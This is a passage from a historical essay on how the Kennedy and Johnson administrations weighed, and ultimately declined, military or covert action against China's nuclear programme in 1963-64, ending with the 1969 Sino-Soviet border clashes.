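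Bundy raised the idea with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, over lunch on 17 May, proposing a "private and serious exchange of views" about the Chinese bomb. Dobrynin turned the conversation to the multilateral force (MLF), a proposed NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles. He complained that West Germany's part in it made it no easier for his government to deal with China's nuclear ambitions. Bundy replied that the fleet would serve Soviet interests by tying West Germany more closely to NATO and discouraging any "adventurous notions" there. Dobrynin still refused to discuss China. Rusk also failed to separate the two subjects. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Soviet Ambassador* records him urging Dobrynin not to let the MLF hold up an agreement against transferring nuclear weapons.

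On 10 June Kennedy announced that Khrushchev would receive an American envoy to discuss a test ban. Arthur Barber, one of Nitze's assistants, thought the envoy should also raise China, and wrote a paper for the negotiators' briefing book called "Aborting the CHICOM Nuclear Capability" ("Chicom" was official shorthand for Chinese Communist). He set out a series of joint steps, from political persuasion, led by Moscow, to "jointly conducted U.S.-Soviet air strikes" on as few plants as necessary. He thought Moscow would never agree to any of this unless Washington dropped or substantially changed the MLF.

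At a cabinet meeting a few weeks before the envoy left, Foster mentioned the possibility of working with Moscow against the Chinese programme, and Kennedy raised the idea of "giving up the MLF concept" as part of a non-proliferation agreement. Bundy saw the MLF as a bargaining point. Rusk objected that the allies were too deeply involved for the United States to abandon it then, and Kennedy did not press him.

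Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded another discussion in his diary on 21 June. Kennedy asked how the negotiators in Moscow should handle China. Foster answered that if the United States could get together with the Soviet Union, the Chinese could be dealt with "even if it required an accidental drop on their facilities". Unredacted prints the two versions of the entry together, showing that the State Department's editors left those words out when they published it and that the Department of Energy later released them.

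Foster apparently did not explain how anyone would stage such an accident. The plants were deep in the interior, where neither American nor Soviet bombers had an innocent reason to fly. The remark may have been a grim joke, but Seaborg wrote it down at the time, so it is better evidence than the airplane story Foster told a year later. Seaborg's note also shows that, shortly before the president sent an envoy to Moscow, he had heard one of his senior advisers speak of bombing the plants with Soviet agreement.

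At the end of June Kennedy discussed the problem with the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, who suggested sending the Chinese a joint note with the Russians. Kennedy thought that a test ban would be ineffective unless somebody found a way to restrain China. Once China tested, he said, the United States would have to resume testing.

### Harriman in Moscow

Harriman, Kennedy's envoy, arrived in Moscow for the test ban talks on 14 July. At their first meeting, on 15 July, Khrushchev withdrew an earlier offer of two or three inspections a year, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. That ended hopes of a complete ban, because the Americans would not accept a ban on underground tests without inspections. But Khrushchev was ready to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

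On the same day, Kennedy instructed Harriman to tell Khrushchev that even a small Chinese force "could be very dangerous to us all". Harriman was also to find out what Khrushchev thought about limiting or preventing China's nuclear development, and whether he was willing "either to take Soviet action or to accept U.S. action" to that end. These instructions are the most direct evidence of what Kennedy wanted from Moscow, although he did not specify what action he meant.

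Khrushchev would not discuss it. Harriman reported on 18 July that he had pressed the subject with Khrushchev and Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, "so far without anything to show for it". He also asked to play down non-proliferation. He explained in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* that if he pursued it, the Soviets would probably bring up the MLF and American nuclear weapons in Europe, and he would have to retreat. Evidently he had no authority to trade away the MLF, so he could not offer what Barber had considered the minimum concession.

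Khrushchev gave several reasons for his lack of interest. He said he could not agree to isolate China as long as France stayed outside the test ban. He played down the split with Beijing and rejected Harriman's argument that a nuclear China might threaten the Soviet Union. He even said that the bomb would make the Chinese more restrained, because whoever lacked nuclear weapons "was the one who shouted the loudest". He also told the Americans that exploding a bomb was not the same as producing weapons. A State Department intelligence report of September 1963, published by the National Security Archive, noted that he had said almost the same thing on a visit to the United States in 1959. He may have believed it or been repeating a safe answer.

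The timing was bad for a frank discussion. A Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping had been in Moscow for ideological talks, which it had just broken off, possibly because Harriman and his party were there. Some Soviet leaders were already dismayed by the quarrel with another socialist state. If news had leaked that Khrushchev had talked to Americans about attacking China, his standing among communist parties abroad would have suffered serious damage. The Chinese were already suspicious. The N.Z. Press Association reported on 23 July that Beijing's official news agency had accused the Kennedy administration of "going all out to woo Soviet co-operation" to keep China from becoming a nuclear power.

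Khrushchev wanted to put political pressure on China. Harriman concluded that Khrushchev hoped to persuade as many countries as possible to sign the test ban, leaving China isolated as the one that refused. Yuri Zhukov, the foreign editor of *Pravda*, told Harriman that "all 130 countries" should join. Criticism from countries in Africa and elsewhere in the developing world would hurt China, which was competing with the Soviet Union for their support. Harriman later reported that the Soviets had insisted that the treaty's withdrawal clause contain no wording that would look like direct Soviet pressure on Beijing.

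Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963), the Chinese ambassador in Warsaw, Wang Bingnan, told his American counterpart two days later that the nuclear powers could use the treaty to consolidate their monopoly, because it still let the United States manufacture weapons and test them underground. The treaty isolated China to some extent, as Khrushchev had hoped, but it did not bind a country that refused to sign.

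Kennedy and Gromyko discussed non-proliferation again in Washington on 10 October. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1963) records that Gromyko again raised the subject together with the MLF. He conceded that an agreement would make China's political situation "more difficult and delicate". Kennedy asked when the Chinese would have a bomb, and Gromyko said he did not know. It is unknown whether Kennedy also sounded him out in private about joint action.

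Some American officials doubted that Washington should want Soviet help. In a paper dated 14 October, Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a Soviet specialist at the State Department, argued that the United States should support the weaker side in the Sino-Soviet dispute. He suggested that a modest Chinese force that could threaten the Soviet Union but not the United States might even be useful. Kennedy, by contrast, had approached Khrushchev on the assumption that Moscow was the more responsible of the two communist governments and that China was the greater danger.

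### Commandos from Taiwan

Planning continued after Harriman failed to win Khrushchev's help. Khrushchev does not seem to have threatened any response to American action, and Washington did not treat his refusal as a warning. On 31 July, four days after Harriman reported on the conversation, William Bundy, an assistant secretary of defense and McGeorge Bundy's older brother, asked the Joint Chiefs to plan a conventional attack on the plants that would cause the "severest impact and delay" to the programme. The next day Kennedy told a press conference that a nuclear China would create a "menacing situation" and that he would like to take steps to make that less likely.

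While the Joint Chiefs worked on the air plan, Taiwan proposed a different method. General Chiang Ching-kuo, the head of its security services and the son of President Chiang Kai-shek, came to Washington in September 1963 at McCone's invitation. A nuclear-armed China would probably end the Nationalists' hope of returning to the mainland. Washington had been holding them back. Harriman (1962), in *Message From the Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs*, had advised the American ambassador in Taipei to turn down Chiang Kai-shek's request for landing ships and bombers for the time being, and to limit American support to two transport aircraft for small air drops.

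On 10 September, Chiang Ching-kuo visited CIA headquarters and discussed airborne raids on China's nuclear plants. The same day he asked McGeorge Bundy for "transportation and technical assistance" for a commando operation. Bundy said that the United States was "very interested in whether something could be planned" to delay China's nuclear growth, but that any such measure needed careful study. He was much less receptive to landing troops to seize territory on the mainland. He warned that a larger operation might push Beijing and Moscow back together or "trigger a major conflict".

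Kennedy was more sceptical when he met Chiang the next day. He questioned whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou, some 2,000 kilometres from Taiwan, without the Chinese shooting them down. Chiang answered that CIA officials had told him the day before that the operation was feasible. Kennedy may have doubted this, because in 1961 the CIA had told him that a landing by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs could succeed, and it had failed within three days. Kennedy told Chiang that he did not want another operation "based more on hope than on realistic appraisals", and that both governments first needed better intelligence about conditions on the mainland.

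The two governments also ran different risks. If a raid led to a wider war, the Nationalists might gain the American support they needed to return to the mainland, but the United States would have to fight a war it wanted to avoid, so Washington had good reason to keep a veto. McCone and Chiang agreed a few days after the meeting with Kennedy to set up a joint planning group to study attacks on nuclear sites by Nationalist teams. They also agreed that no operation would go ahead without approval from the highest levels of both governments. Little is known about what the group did. The CIA went on studying sabotage teams and other covert methods until at least the start of 1964.

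Even a successful raid on Baotou would not have achieved its purpose, because there was no plutonium reactor there. In the autumn of 1963 the Americans tried to find out whether the supposed reactor was running by sending a Nationalist pilot over the site in a U-2 spy plane with an infrared camera, but the flight failed. If the reactor had been running, an attack might have spread radioactive material, and that risk would have ruled out an attack.

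### The air plan

The planners also had trouble with the conventional attack. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs since October 1962, wrote on 4 November 1963 that he was not satisfied with an "Operational Air Plan (China)". Two weeks later he gave the Chiefs a paper on preventing or delaying the Chinese bomb, headed "Unconventional Warfare Program BRAVO". The heading suggests sabotage or a commando raid.

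That autumn Stewart Alsop, a columnist with access to Kennedy and his advisers, wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the president's inner circle had agreed in principle to use whatever means were necessary to stop China from becoming a nuclear power. He called destroying China's nuclear plants a "technically easy problem" that would take a "few rather small bangs".

The Joint Chiefs finished their conventional plan in mid-December and judged the attack feasible, but it required a large number of sorties (individual aircraft flights). Burr reported in 2014 that the plan had not yet surfaced, so the exact number is unknown. The plants were large industrial sites deep inside China, and crews would have had to hit them heavily enough to cause a long delay. The United States could not have passed off an attack of that size as an accident or the work of an anonymous airplane, and the Chinese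 could easily have mistaken it for the start of a general war.

The Chiefs also proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same plants, probably because a conventional attack would have needed so many sorties. A few nuclear weapons could have replaced many conventional bombers, but the United States would then have used nuclear weapons against a country that had none, to keep it from getting them. Burr and Richelson have no doubt that senior officials disregarded the proposal. A conventional attack was too large to be discreet, and a smaller nuclear one would have been much harder to justify.

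Covert action was the remaining possibility. The Chiefs recommended that several agencies consider it together. William Bundy was not sure that anything was "really feasible" but suggested referring it to the Special Group, the committee that oversaw CIA covert operations. On 13 December Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, passed the matter to McCone.

### Talk or serious planning?

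The historian Gordon Chang first documented these discussions publicly in 1988. McGeorge Bundy replied in a book published that year that they had been no more than talk. Bundy saw Kennedy almost daily, which gives his account some authority. But he had approached Dobrynin and encouraged Chiang Ching-kuo, so he had an interest in making the episode sound harmless.

Bundy was wrong about the planning. The Pentagon requested and received an attack plan, and the CIA and the Nationalists agreed to plan raids together. An attempted reconnaissance flight to find out whether a target was safe to bomb also went beyond discussion. But armed forces plan many operations that no president wants, so the existence of a plan is not enough to establish what Kennedy intended.

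Historians disagree most sharply about the instructions of 15 July, which are worded vaguely enough to allow two readings. Chang, followed by Burr and Richelson, reads them as an attempt to arrange joint action against China, political at first and military if necessary. Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of strategy, argues that Kennedy had no specific action in mind and was not really pressing for a strike.

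Kennedy had probably not excluded force. He wanted to know whether Khrushchev would "accept" American action, and the United States did not need Soviet acceptance to wage a propaganda campaign or restrict trade. As the Joint Chiefs had explained in April, Soviet consent mattered mainly for military measures. Barber had included air strikes in the negotiators' briefing book, and Foster had mentioned an accidental drop when Kennedy asked how to handle the subject of China in Moscow.

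Freedman's other point, that Kennedy was not pressing for a strike, is more persuasive. Foster later claimed that the president had been willing to sacrifice the MLF for Soviet help in acting against China, "if necessary physically". Kennedy did raise the idea of such a trade, but he gave way when Rusk objected, and Harriman went to Moscow without the one concession that might have interested Khrushchev. A president determined to destroy the plants would probably have offered more. Kennedy also questioned the proposed raid on Baotou while his national security assistant and the CIA were encouraging its sponsor. No known record shows him ordering an attack or setting a date for one.

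Kennedy seems to have wanted a usable option and hoped that Moscow would make it less dangerous. We cannot know what he would have done without Soviet help, because he was assassinated on 22 November 1963, about three weeks before the Joint Chiefs completed the air plan. He also never received a detailed analysis from a civilian official of what an attack would achieve. Robert Johnson, a member of Rostow's staff, finished the first one in April 1964.

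## Why the United States let China test, 1963–1965

Before Robert Johnson studied how to attack China's nuclear plants, he studied what China could do with a bomb. His first draft, completed in June 1963, ran to more than 200 pages. By October he had cut it to about half that length and won the broad agreement of officials from the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA and two smaller agencies. According to Burr and Richelson, Kennedy probably never saw it.

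### A cautious nuclear power

Robert Johnson argued in *A Chinese Communist Nuclear Detonation and Nuclear Capability* (1963) that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance in Asia "for the indefinite future". His main reason was the "great asymmetry" between the United States and China. American forces could destroy China as a functioning state, while for many years Chinese weapons could reach only American bases and allies in Asia. An attack on those bases would do significant but "hardly crippling" damage and would expose China to destruction.

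Robert Johnson thought the bomb might even make Chinese leaders more careful in a crisis. Their first bombers and missiles would be easy to destroy on the ground, so they would have to assume that any major aggression might bring an American attack on the mainland. Schelling had warned that exposed forces can also tempt their owner to strike first, but China could not destroy enough of the American arsenal to gain by doing so. Johnson drew on a RAND study of a China with a hundred weapons and effective means of delivering them. Even if that China struck first, American nuclear forces in the Pacific, with some reinforcement, could destroy enough of its remaining weapons to end the serious threat to the American position there.

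If China acquired nuclear weapons, the United States could no longer use its own against the mainland with little fear of nuclear retaliation. Robert Johnson did not think losing this freedom mattered much. He argued that using nuclear weapons would already do so much political damage that the threat was hard to believe, and that the threat was irrelevant to guerrilla warfare, which was how Asian communists mostly fought.

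The political effects worried him more. He expected China to put pressure on its neighbours with the bomb in the background, making them slower to resist insurgents or ask for American help. China might also test American commitments with small military moves, for example around the Nationalist-held islands just off the mainland, which many European allies did not want to fight over. He recommended that Washington reassure friendly governments, keep enough conventional forces in Asia to respond quickly, and react calmly to the test.

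Robert Komer, who worked for Bundy on the National Security Council staff, wrote to him in November 1963 that if China was going to remain "basically cautious", "there would be less incentive for us" to attack its plants.

### The study of direct action

Rostow had promised Rusk a detailed study of such an attack, and Robert Johnson finished it on 14 April 1964. *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* (Johnson 1964) gave as much attention to justifying an attack as to carrying one out. The United States might justify an open attack as a response to Chinese aggression against another country, or as a way to enforce arms control agreements that China had defied. A covert attack would need no public justification if the United States could hide its role. Johnson thought an open attack without such a justification, whether by the United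 States alone or jointly with Moscow, would do too much political damage. He excluded that option from the start, and to that extent the study assumed its most important conclusion.

Arms control offered little hope of stopping China's test. France was unlikely to sign agreements to prevent new nuclear powers, and the Soviet Union would probably not accept them without France. Even a treaty that provided for economic sanctions would not authorise bombing. China would probably have tested a bomb before anyone could negotiate such a treaty, and would then be an existing nuclear power like France.

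George Rathjens, an official at Foster's agency, later summarised the study, and Burr and Richelson use his summary to list four methods of attack.

| Method | What it could achieve | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| American air attack | Disable the known plants without nuclear weapons | Many sorties, impossible to hide |
| Nationalist air attack | Very little, since Taiwan had no real bomber force | American help would be obvious |
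| Ground attack by agents in China | Nothing | No suitable agents there |
| Air drop of Nationalist saboteurs | Damage a plant without destroying it | Possible retaliation against Taiwan |

Robert Johnson thought sabotage was the most politically feasible method. A team of a hundred might overwhelm the guards for a while and wreck key equipment before the Chinese killed them. After one raid the guards at every other plant would be alert, so the teams would have to strike at nearly the same time. The Chinese might make superficial repairs, and American analysts would then be unable to tell from photographs whether a reactor still worked.

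Any attack would stop the programme for only a few years "at best", perhaps four or five. The United States would then have to decide whether to attack again in worse conditions, because the Chinese would probably rebuild underground and strengthen their air defences. Stopping the programme for longer would mean destroying the laboratories and probably killing the scientists and engineers. Photographs could not show which buildings were laboratories, and an attack on scientists would be even harder to justify than one on factories.

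The delay would be shorter if the attackers missed a facility. Robert Johnson knew of two production plants, at Baotou and Lanzhou, and thought two other areas might well contain plutonium facilities. He asked how the world would react to a "half-finished U.S. effort" if China went on making bombs afterwards.

China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia. Its propagandists would describe the raid as a white country's attempt to keep non-white countries militarily inferior, and he expected many people to agree. An attack would also contradict Washington's campaign to persuade Asians that a Chinese bomb did not matter very much. He thought the best argument for an attack was that destroying the plants would remove India's immediate reason to build a bomb, and perhaps Japan's.

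He thought the Soviet Union was "very unlikely" to retaliate against American forces for a non-nuclear attack confined to the plants, but also very unlikely to say so beforehand. The United States would therefore have to act without the Soviet consent that the Joint Chiefs had considered so valuable in 1963. He concluded that the Chinese bomb did not justify "great political costs or high military risks", and that any American attack on the plants should be part of a response to major Chinese aggression.

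### What American intelligence got wrong

Robert Johnson rightly doubted that he knew all the targets. He also misjudged the two he knew of, because he relied on intelligence estimates that China would use plutonium for its first bomb. In his 1963 study, he expected the Lanzhou uranium plant to begin production in 1966 at the earliest, and more probably in 1968 or 1969, but the plant produced its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1964.

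In early August 1964 an American satellite photographed a tower and instrument sites at Lop Nur, in western China. CIA analysts concluded that this was a nuclear test site that could be ready in two months. Yet on 26 August they estimated that China would not test until "sometime after the end of 1964". They believed that China's only known plutonium reactor, a suspected one at Baotou, had started up early that year, and that China would need at least eighteen months from then to produce a device. That meant mid-1965 at the earliest. They recognised that preparing a test site so far ahead of the bomb would be odd, and suggested that the Chinese might be allowing extra time because Lop Nur was so remote.

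Allen Whiting, a China specialist in the State Department's intelligence bureau, thought the Chinese would not have put up the tower unless a test was near. He also trusted a report that Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, had told the president of Mali to expect a test in October. Two nuclear weapons advisers, Albert and Richard Latter, told the CIA that it had wrongly assumed the bomb would use plutonium. Burr notes in *The United States, China, and the Bomb* that even Whiting did not know Lanzhou was producing weapons-grade uranium. Whiting got the date nearly right because he relied on what the Chinese were building and saying, rather than trying to calculate when they would have enough plutonium.

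On 15 October, the day before China exploded its bomb, the CIA's scientists gave up the August estimate. They now thought a test could come at any time and would certainly come within six to eight months.

For a few days after the explosion, American officials still thought the bomb had probably used plutonium. On 17 October, McCone told the National Security Council that Lanzhou was unfinished and would not operate for two or three years (McCone, 1964, *Memorandum for the Record*). He explained how Baotou and a second suspected reactor near Yumen could have supplied the plutonium. Two days later, Seaborg told congressional leaders that the bomb had probably used plutonium (State Department, 1964, *Memorandum for the Record*). By then American aircraft had collected radioactive debris from the explosion, and it contained uranium-235. In early November, the State Department's analysts still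 could not explain where China had got the uranium. In December, a U-2 with infrared sensors confirmed that Lanzhou was running.

The table compares the American picture of the main sites in 1964 with what the Chinese were doing there.

| Site | American view | Actual role |
|---|---|---|
| Baotou | Plutonium reactor | Made a uranium compound used in enrichment |
| Lanzhou | Unfinished, years from production | Source of the uranium for the first bomb |
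| Jiuquan | Suspected reactor, possibly running | Reactor unfinished, but workers there made the bomb's core |
| Institute near Beijing | Nuclear research | Also made the uranium gas that Lanzhou enriched |
| Qinghai | Not on the list of targets | Weapons design |

(Jiuquan is almost certainly the site that McCone placed near Yumen.)

The effect of a strike based on this intelligence would have depended on its date and targets. The Joint Chiefs finished their air plan in mid-December 1963, about a month before Lanzhou produced its first weapons-grade uranium. An air attack then on both known plants would have destroyed Lanzhou, the plant that mattered, even though the planners thought it was the less urgent target. A commando raid on Baotou alone would have left Lanzhou untouched.

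By late summer 1964, bombing the plants at Baotou and Lanzhou could no longer prevent China's first test. Workers at Jiuquan had made the first nuclear components in April, and on 19 August they assembled a complete test device to check its design. An attack in September would have cut off the supply of material for later bombs, but China could still have exploded the bomb it had, perhaps within weeks of the raid. The United States would then have had to explain the kind of half-finished effort that Robert Johnson had warned about.

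### The decision of 15 September 1964

When President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers Rusk, McNamara, Bundy and McCone met for lunch on 15 September, they did not know that China's bomb already existed. They first discussed whether to send a U-2 over Lop Nur. Rusk said the exact date of the test did not matter to him, because the test was inevitable and he knew of no political action he would take if he had the date. McCone objected that with better information the president could write privately to Khrushchev, or the United States could consult its allies and prepare the press.

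The four men preferred to let the test happen rather than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", according to Bundy's record of the decision, which Burr and Richelson quote. But they left open attacking the plants during any "military hostilities" with China. They also left open exploring joint steps with Moscow, such as a warning to China against testing or even "a possible agreement to cooperate in preventive military action". Rusk was to approach Dobrynin soon. President Johnson approved these recommendations the same day.

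The advisers had some reason to try Moscow again. That same day Khrushchev, angered by Mao's remarks about the Soviet border in the Far East, threatened to defend it with "up-to-date weapons of annihilation". Rusk's calendar shows two appointments with Dobrynin in the following two weeks, but no American record of any talk about China has survived. But Bundy told Dobrynin over lunch on 25 September that Washington was ready for private and serious talks about the Chinese bomb if the Soviet government was interested.

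According to Bundy's account of the lunch, Dobrynin did not reply directly but made clear that his government already took a Chinese nuclear capability "for granted". He said it had no importance against either the Soviet Union or the United States, and implied that its psychological effect in Asia did not matter to Moscow. He spoke freely about the split with Beijing and blamed it on Mao's "personal megalomania", but he expected the two countries to be reconciled in the long run. He also gently reminded Bundy that the alliance treaty between the Soviet Union and China was still in force.

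With joint action ruled out, Washington concentrated on reducing the political effect of the test. On 29 September Rusk announced that China might soon explode a bomb and that the United States had already taken this into account in its military planning. Several ambassadors later told him that the warning had helped.

### The case for attacking

Bundy was probably the most senior official who still wanted to consider an attack. In early 1964, after Komer had again advised against overreacting, Bundy asked for more work on preventive action and wrote that he was "for it". The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* quotes him as writing "I'm for this" and presents this as support for a strike. Burr and Richelson are more cautious, noting that he might have meant only that he wanted further analysis. In April, Bundy and a colleague complained that a summary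 of Robert Johnson's views "defused the issue too much", because the political consequences of a Chinese bomb would be far greater than the summary suggested.

At a planning lunch on 17 September, Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official, made the fullest argument for a strike. Komer's report suggests that those present did not know about the president's decision two days earlier. Rowen accepted that a few Chinese bombs would make little difference at first, but he thought his colleagues should look fifteen years ahead. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb fifteen years before, and Soviet power had grown enormously since. By 1979, he argued, China might have crude intercontinental missiles, and the United States might have spent $30 billion on missile defence because of them. He added that India could build a bomb in about a year.

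He believed that a limited non-nuclear air attack could destroy the two main plants and delay the programme by two to five years. The United States could justify the attack openly, wait for a crisis in Southeast Asia, or attack in secret and hope that Beijing would say nothing.

Robert Johnson replied that China was much less advanced than the Soviet Union had been in 1949, and that countries such as Israel would have their own reasons to build a bomb whatever happened to China. Others worried that if the United States bombed China's plants, Egypt might feel entitled to bomb Israel's. Rostow argued that the Soviet Union had become more cautious after it got the bomb. Rowen "gladly conceded" that he had combined the best case for an American attack with the worst case for what China would do if left alone.

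Rowen's long view was a fair challenge to Robert Johnson, who had admitted that analysis beyond five or ten years was "most hazardous". But it did not fit Rowen's own remedy very well. A delay of two to five years would not remove a danger fifteen years away unless the United States kept attacking or the first raid discouraged China from rebuilding. Rowen expected the first raid to discourage China. Robert Johnson thought that one attack would not be enough and that repeating it two or three times would be very difficult.

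Rowen's office was still more alarmed in October. In a paper produced nine days before the test, it assumed that China's nuclear forces would grow rapidly and warned that by 1980 any serious conflict with China might kill 100 million Americans. Burr calls the paper an outlier, since most government analysts by then expected China to be cautious.

In December, after the test, Rathjens criticised Robert Johnson's conclusions. He argued that comparing the two arsenals understated the danger, because losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than a similar loss would hurt China. This could apply only once Chinese weapons could reach American cities, and Robert Johnson had already conceded that Washington might then be unwilling to run even a small risk over a minor issue. Rathjens also thought Robert Johnson had given too little weight to how much an attack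 would discourage other countries that were considering a bomb. This was a better objection, at least in the case of India, though it is impossible to know whether an attack on China would have prevented India's first nuclear test in 1974.

The Nationalists on Taiwan were much closer to the danger. Chiang Kai-shek demanded action against the plants before China could deliver its bombs. His foreign minister told a CIA visitor on 23 October that people in Taipei feared three small bombs could destroy the island's main cities, and that knowing the United States would retaliate after they were dead would be little comfort. The next day Chiang said, "we are the target." State Department records show McNamara assuring congressional leaders that the United States had 2,700 nuclear weapons on alert that would survive an attack, and that 800 were enough to inflict unacceptable damage on the Soviet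 Union. But Chiang doubted that Washington would use such weapons for Taiwan, and thought doing so would be useless once the island had been destroyed. He also wanted a war that would return him to the mainland, so American officials had reason to discount his advice. Rusk told the Nationalists that Beijing would act cautiously to avoid losing its nuclear plants.

Some American officers continued to consider striking first. In the spring of 1965 Nitze, by then secretary of the navy, and other navy officials proposed sinking China's first missile-carrying submarine on its maiden voyage. They believed China would have one within a few years, but China did not launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s.

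### The Gilpatric Committee

After the test, President Johnson appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, the former deputy secretary of defense, to recommend ways to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. He did not ask for a new plan of attack. The committee, whose members were senior figures from earlier administrations, including Allen Dulles, reported on 21 January 1965.

The committee's staff considered destroying China's plants as part of a radical programme against all new nuclear forces. The United States would also have blockaded France's Pacific test site, promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and withdrawn many of its tactical nuclear weapons from Europe. The programme was at least consistent, since it would have applied to an ally as well as an enemy and limited the United States itself. But blockading the French site would have been a disaster for NATO, and the committee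 rejected the programme.

The committee instead called for a treaty against spreading or acquiring nuclear weapons and a complete test ban. It also proposed that the nuclear powers verifiably stop producing nuclear material for weapons and limit their missiles. It wanted to offer inducements to governments tempted to build a bomb and to apply pressure if those failed. For example, it said Washington should tell Israel that it would lose American assurances against an Arab attack if it developed nuclear weapons. The committee suggested that the United States re-examine its whole policy toward China and draw Beijing into arms control.

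The report was unwelcome, partly because it questioned the MLF, which President Johnson and Rusk still supported. Rusk called it "as explosive as a nuclear weapon". Rusk was not even sure that Washington should oppose every new nuclear power, and in November he had wondered aloud whether it might be useful for India or Japan to have its own bomb against China. The president restricted the report to cabinet members. According to Burr, people who were involved disagreed about whether it had any effect. Seaborg thought that other events mattered more. Spurgeon Keeny, the committee's staff director, believed that the president came to take proliferation seriously because of the report, and that it prepared him to support a non-proliferation treaty in 1966.

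### Explaining the restraint

Dobrynin's answer ended any hope of joint action. Burr and Richelson write that it effectively settled the argument over direct action, but President Johnson had ruled out an unprovoked attack by the United States alone ten days earlier. His advisers already knew about Khrushchev's refusal in 1963 and may have expected another. If so, the Soviet attitude influenced the decision mainly because the United States would have had to bear the blame for an attack alone. Fear of Soviet retaliation was probably less important, since Robert Johnson had judged retaliation very unlikely in a study that officials from several agencies had reviewed.

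The presidential election of 3 November also made an attack unattractive. President Johnson was campaigning as the candidate of peace against Barry Goldwater, and had joked to a reporter that he couldn't let "Goldwater and Red China both get the bomb at the same time". The best evidence that the election influenced him is that he approved a U-2 flight over Lop Nur on 15 September, but dropped it with his advisers on 5 October. According to a CIA telegram, the main reason was the risk of an incident in the month before the election. A president unwilling to risk one spy plane was unlikely to send a large bomber force. But Johnson still did not attack after winning easily, although Chiang kept asking him to, which suggests that the election was not the only obstacle. This evidence is imperfect, because an attack was harder to justify once China had the bomb.

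The war in Vietnam explains more of what happened after the election. President Johnson wanted to keep China out of the war, and bombing Chinese nuclear plants clearly risked bringing it in. But the war was also the most likely source of the "military hostilities" in which his advisers were prepared to attack the plants. On 2 November McNamara told the Joint Chiefs that China's nuclear programme was a greater long-term threat than North Vietnam, and that its plants would be worth attacking if the United States began heavy bombing of the North. Heavy bombing began in 1965, but Johnson kept it away from China.

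Robert Johnson's influence is harder to establish. The copy of his April study in the president's library has no marks showing that the president or Bundy read it. But around 1 May Rusk sent the president a short summary of Johnson's work, which called preventive action "undesirable except possibly as part of general action" against major Chinese aggression. Rusk helped draft the decision of 15 September, which made almost the same exception. The study therefore probably affected the decision through Rusk, though he may only have found in it good reasons for a view he already held.

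The political scientist Rachel Whitlark emphasises the beliefs that leaders bring to office about the spread of nuclear weapons and about particular adversaries. Comparing Kennedy with Johnson gives this some support. Both had Rusk, McNamara, Bundy and McCone as advisers, and both received the same answer from Moscow. Yet Kennedy called the prospect of a Chinese bomb intolerable and pressed his officials for ways to stop it, while Johnson made no public threats and accepted the test. But much else had changed by September 1964, when a detailed analysis of an attack was available and both the test and the presidential election were near. There is also little direct evidence of what Johnson believed about a Chinese bomb apart from his decision to accept the test, which is what his beliefs are supposed to explain.

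Kennedy's and Johnson's beliefs about the danger of a Chinese bomb help explain how hard each looked for a way to attack, but they are less useful for explaining why neither did. Kennedy was much more alarmed than Johnson, yet he did not order an attack either. Both presidents would have had to accept some risk of war with China, without Soviet support, to delay its bomb by a few years. Even a president who thought the bomb dangerous could decide that the delay was not worth the risk.

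## The Soviet threat to strike China in 1969

By 1969 the Soviet Union was the country most likely to attack China's nuclear plants. Soviet officials had declined to discuss such an attack with the Americans in 1963 and 1964, but now they were asking Americans how the United States would react to one. The question alone does not show whether they planned to attack. They may have wanted to know how the United States would respond to a strike, or they may only have wanted to frighten China and hoped it would hear that they had asked.

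### The fighting on the border

China and the Soviet Union disagreed about who owned hundreds of small islands in the Amur and Ussuri rivers, which formed part of their border under a treaty of 1860. China said the border followed the main channel, while the Soviet Union said it followed the Chinese bank. Soviet negotiators accepted the Chinese position in a 1964 draft agreement but never signed it. The islands were worth very little. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson 2010), a study by the American research organisation CNA, treats the fighting over them as an outlet for the wider quarrel between the two communist governments.

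That quarrel had become more dangerous by the late 1960s. Between 1965 and 1969 the Soviet Union increased its forces near the border from 14 divisions to at least 27, and in 1967 it began to deploy nuclear missiles with a range of 500 miles there. In August 1968 it invaded Czechoslovakia and then claimed a right to intervene in other socialist countries. Chinese leaders feared that China might be next.

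On the night of 1 March 1969, about 300 Chinese soldiers hid on Zhenbao, an island in the Ussuri River that Russians call Damansky. The next morning, a Chinese patrol crossed the ice in full view. When Soviet guards came to order it off the island, as they usually did, the Chinese opened fire. The Soviet foreign ministry counted 31 dead, while *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001) puts the number at about 50.

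Gerson argues that Mao meant the ambush as a deterrent, a small, planned attack to show that China was not afraid to fight. The troops had orders to finish quickly and withdraw. But Soviet leaders saw the attack as the act of a hostile and reckless government. The two sides fought again on Zhenbao on 15 March, and most historians think the Soviets started it. The Soviets used at least 50 tanks and armoured vehicles and fired about 10,000 artillery rounds. They also put their nuclear missile forces in the Far East on alert for several days.

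Moscow then combined offers of talks with threats. On 21 March Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, tried to telephone Mao, but the Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and would not connect him. Moscow formally proposed talks on 29 March and 11 April. Meanwhile, Soviet announcers, broadcasting in Mandarin, said that Soviet rockets had a practically unlimited range and could carry nuclear warheads, and that China had nothing to match them. When reporters asked, Soviet officials denied making any nuclear threat.

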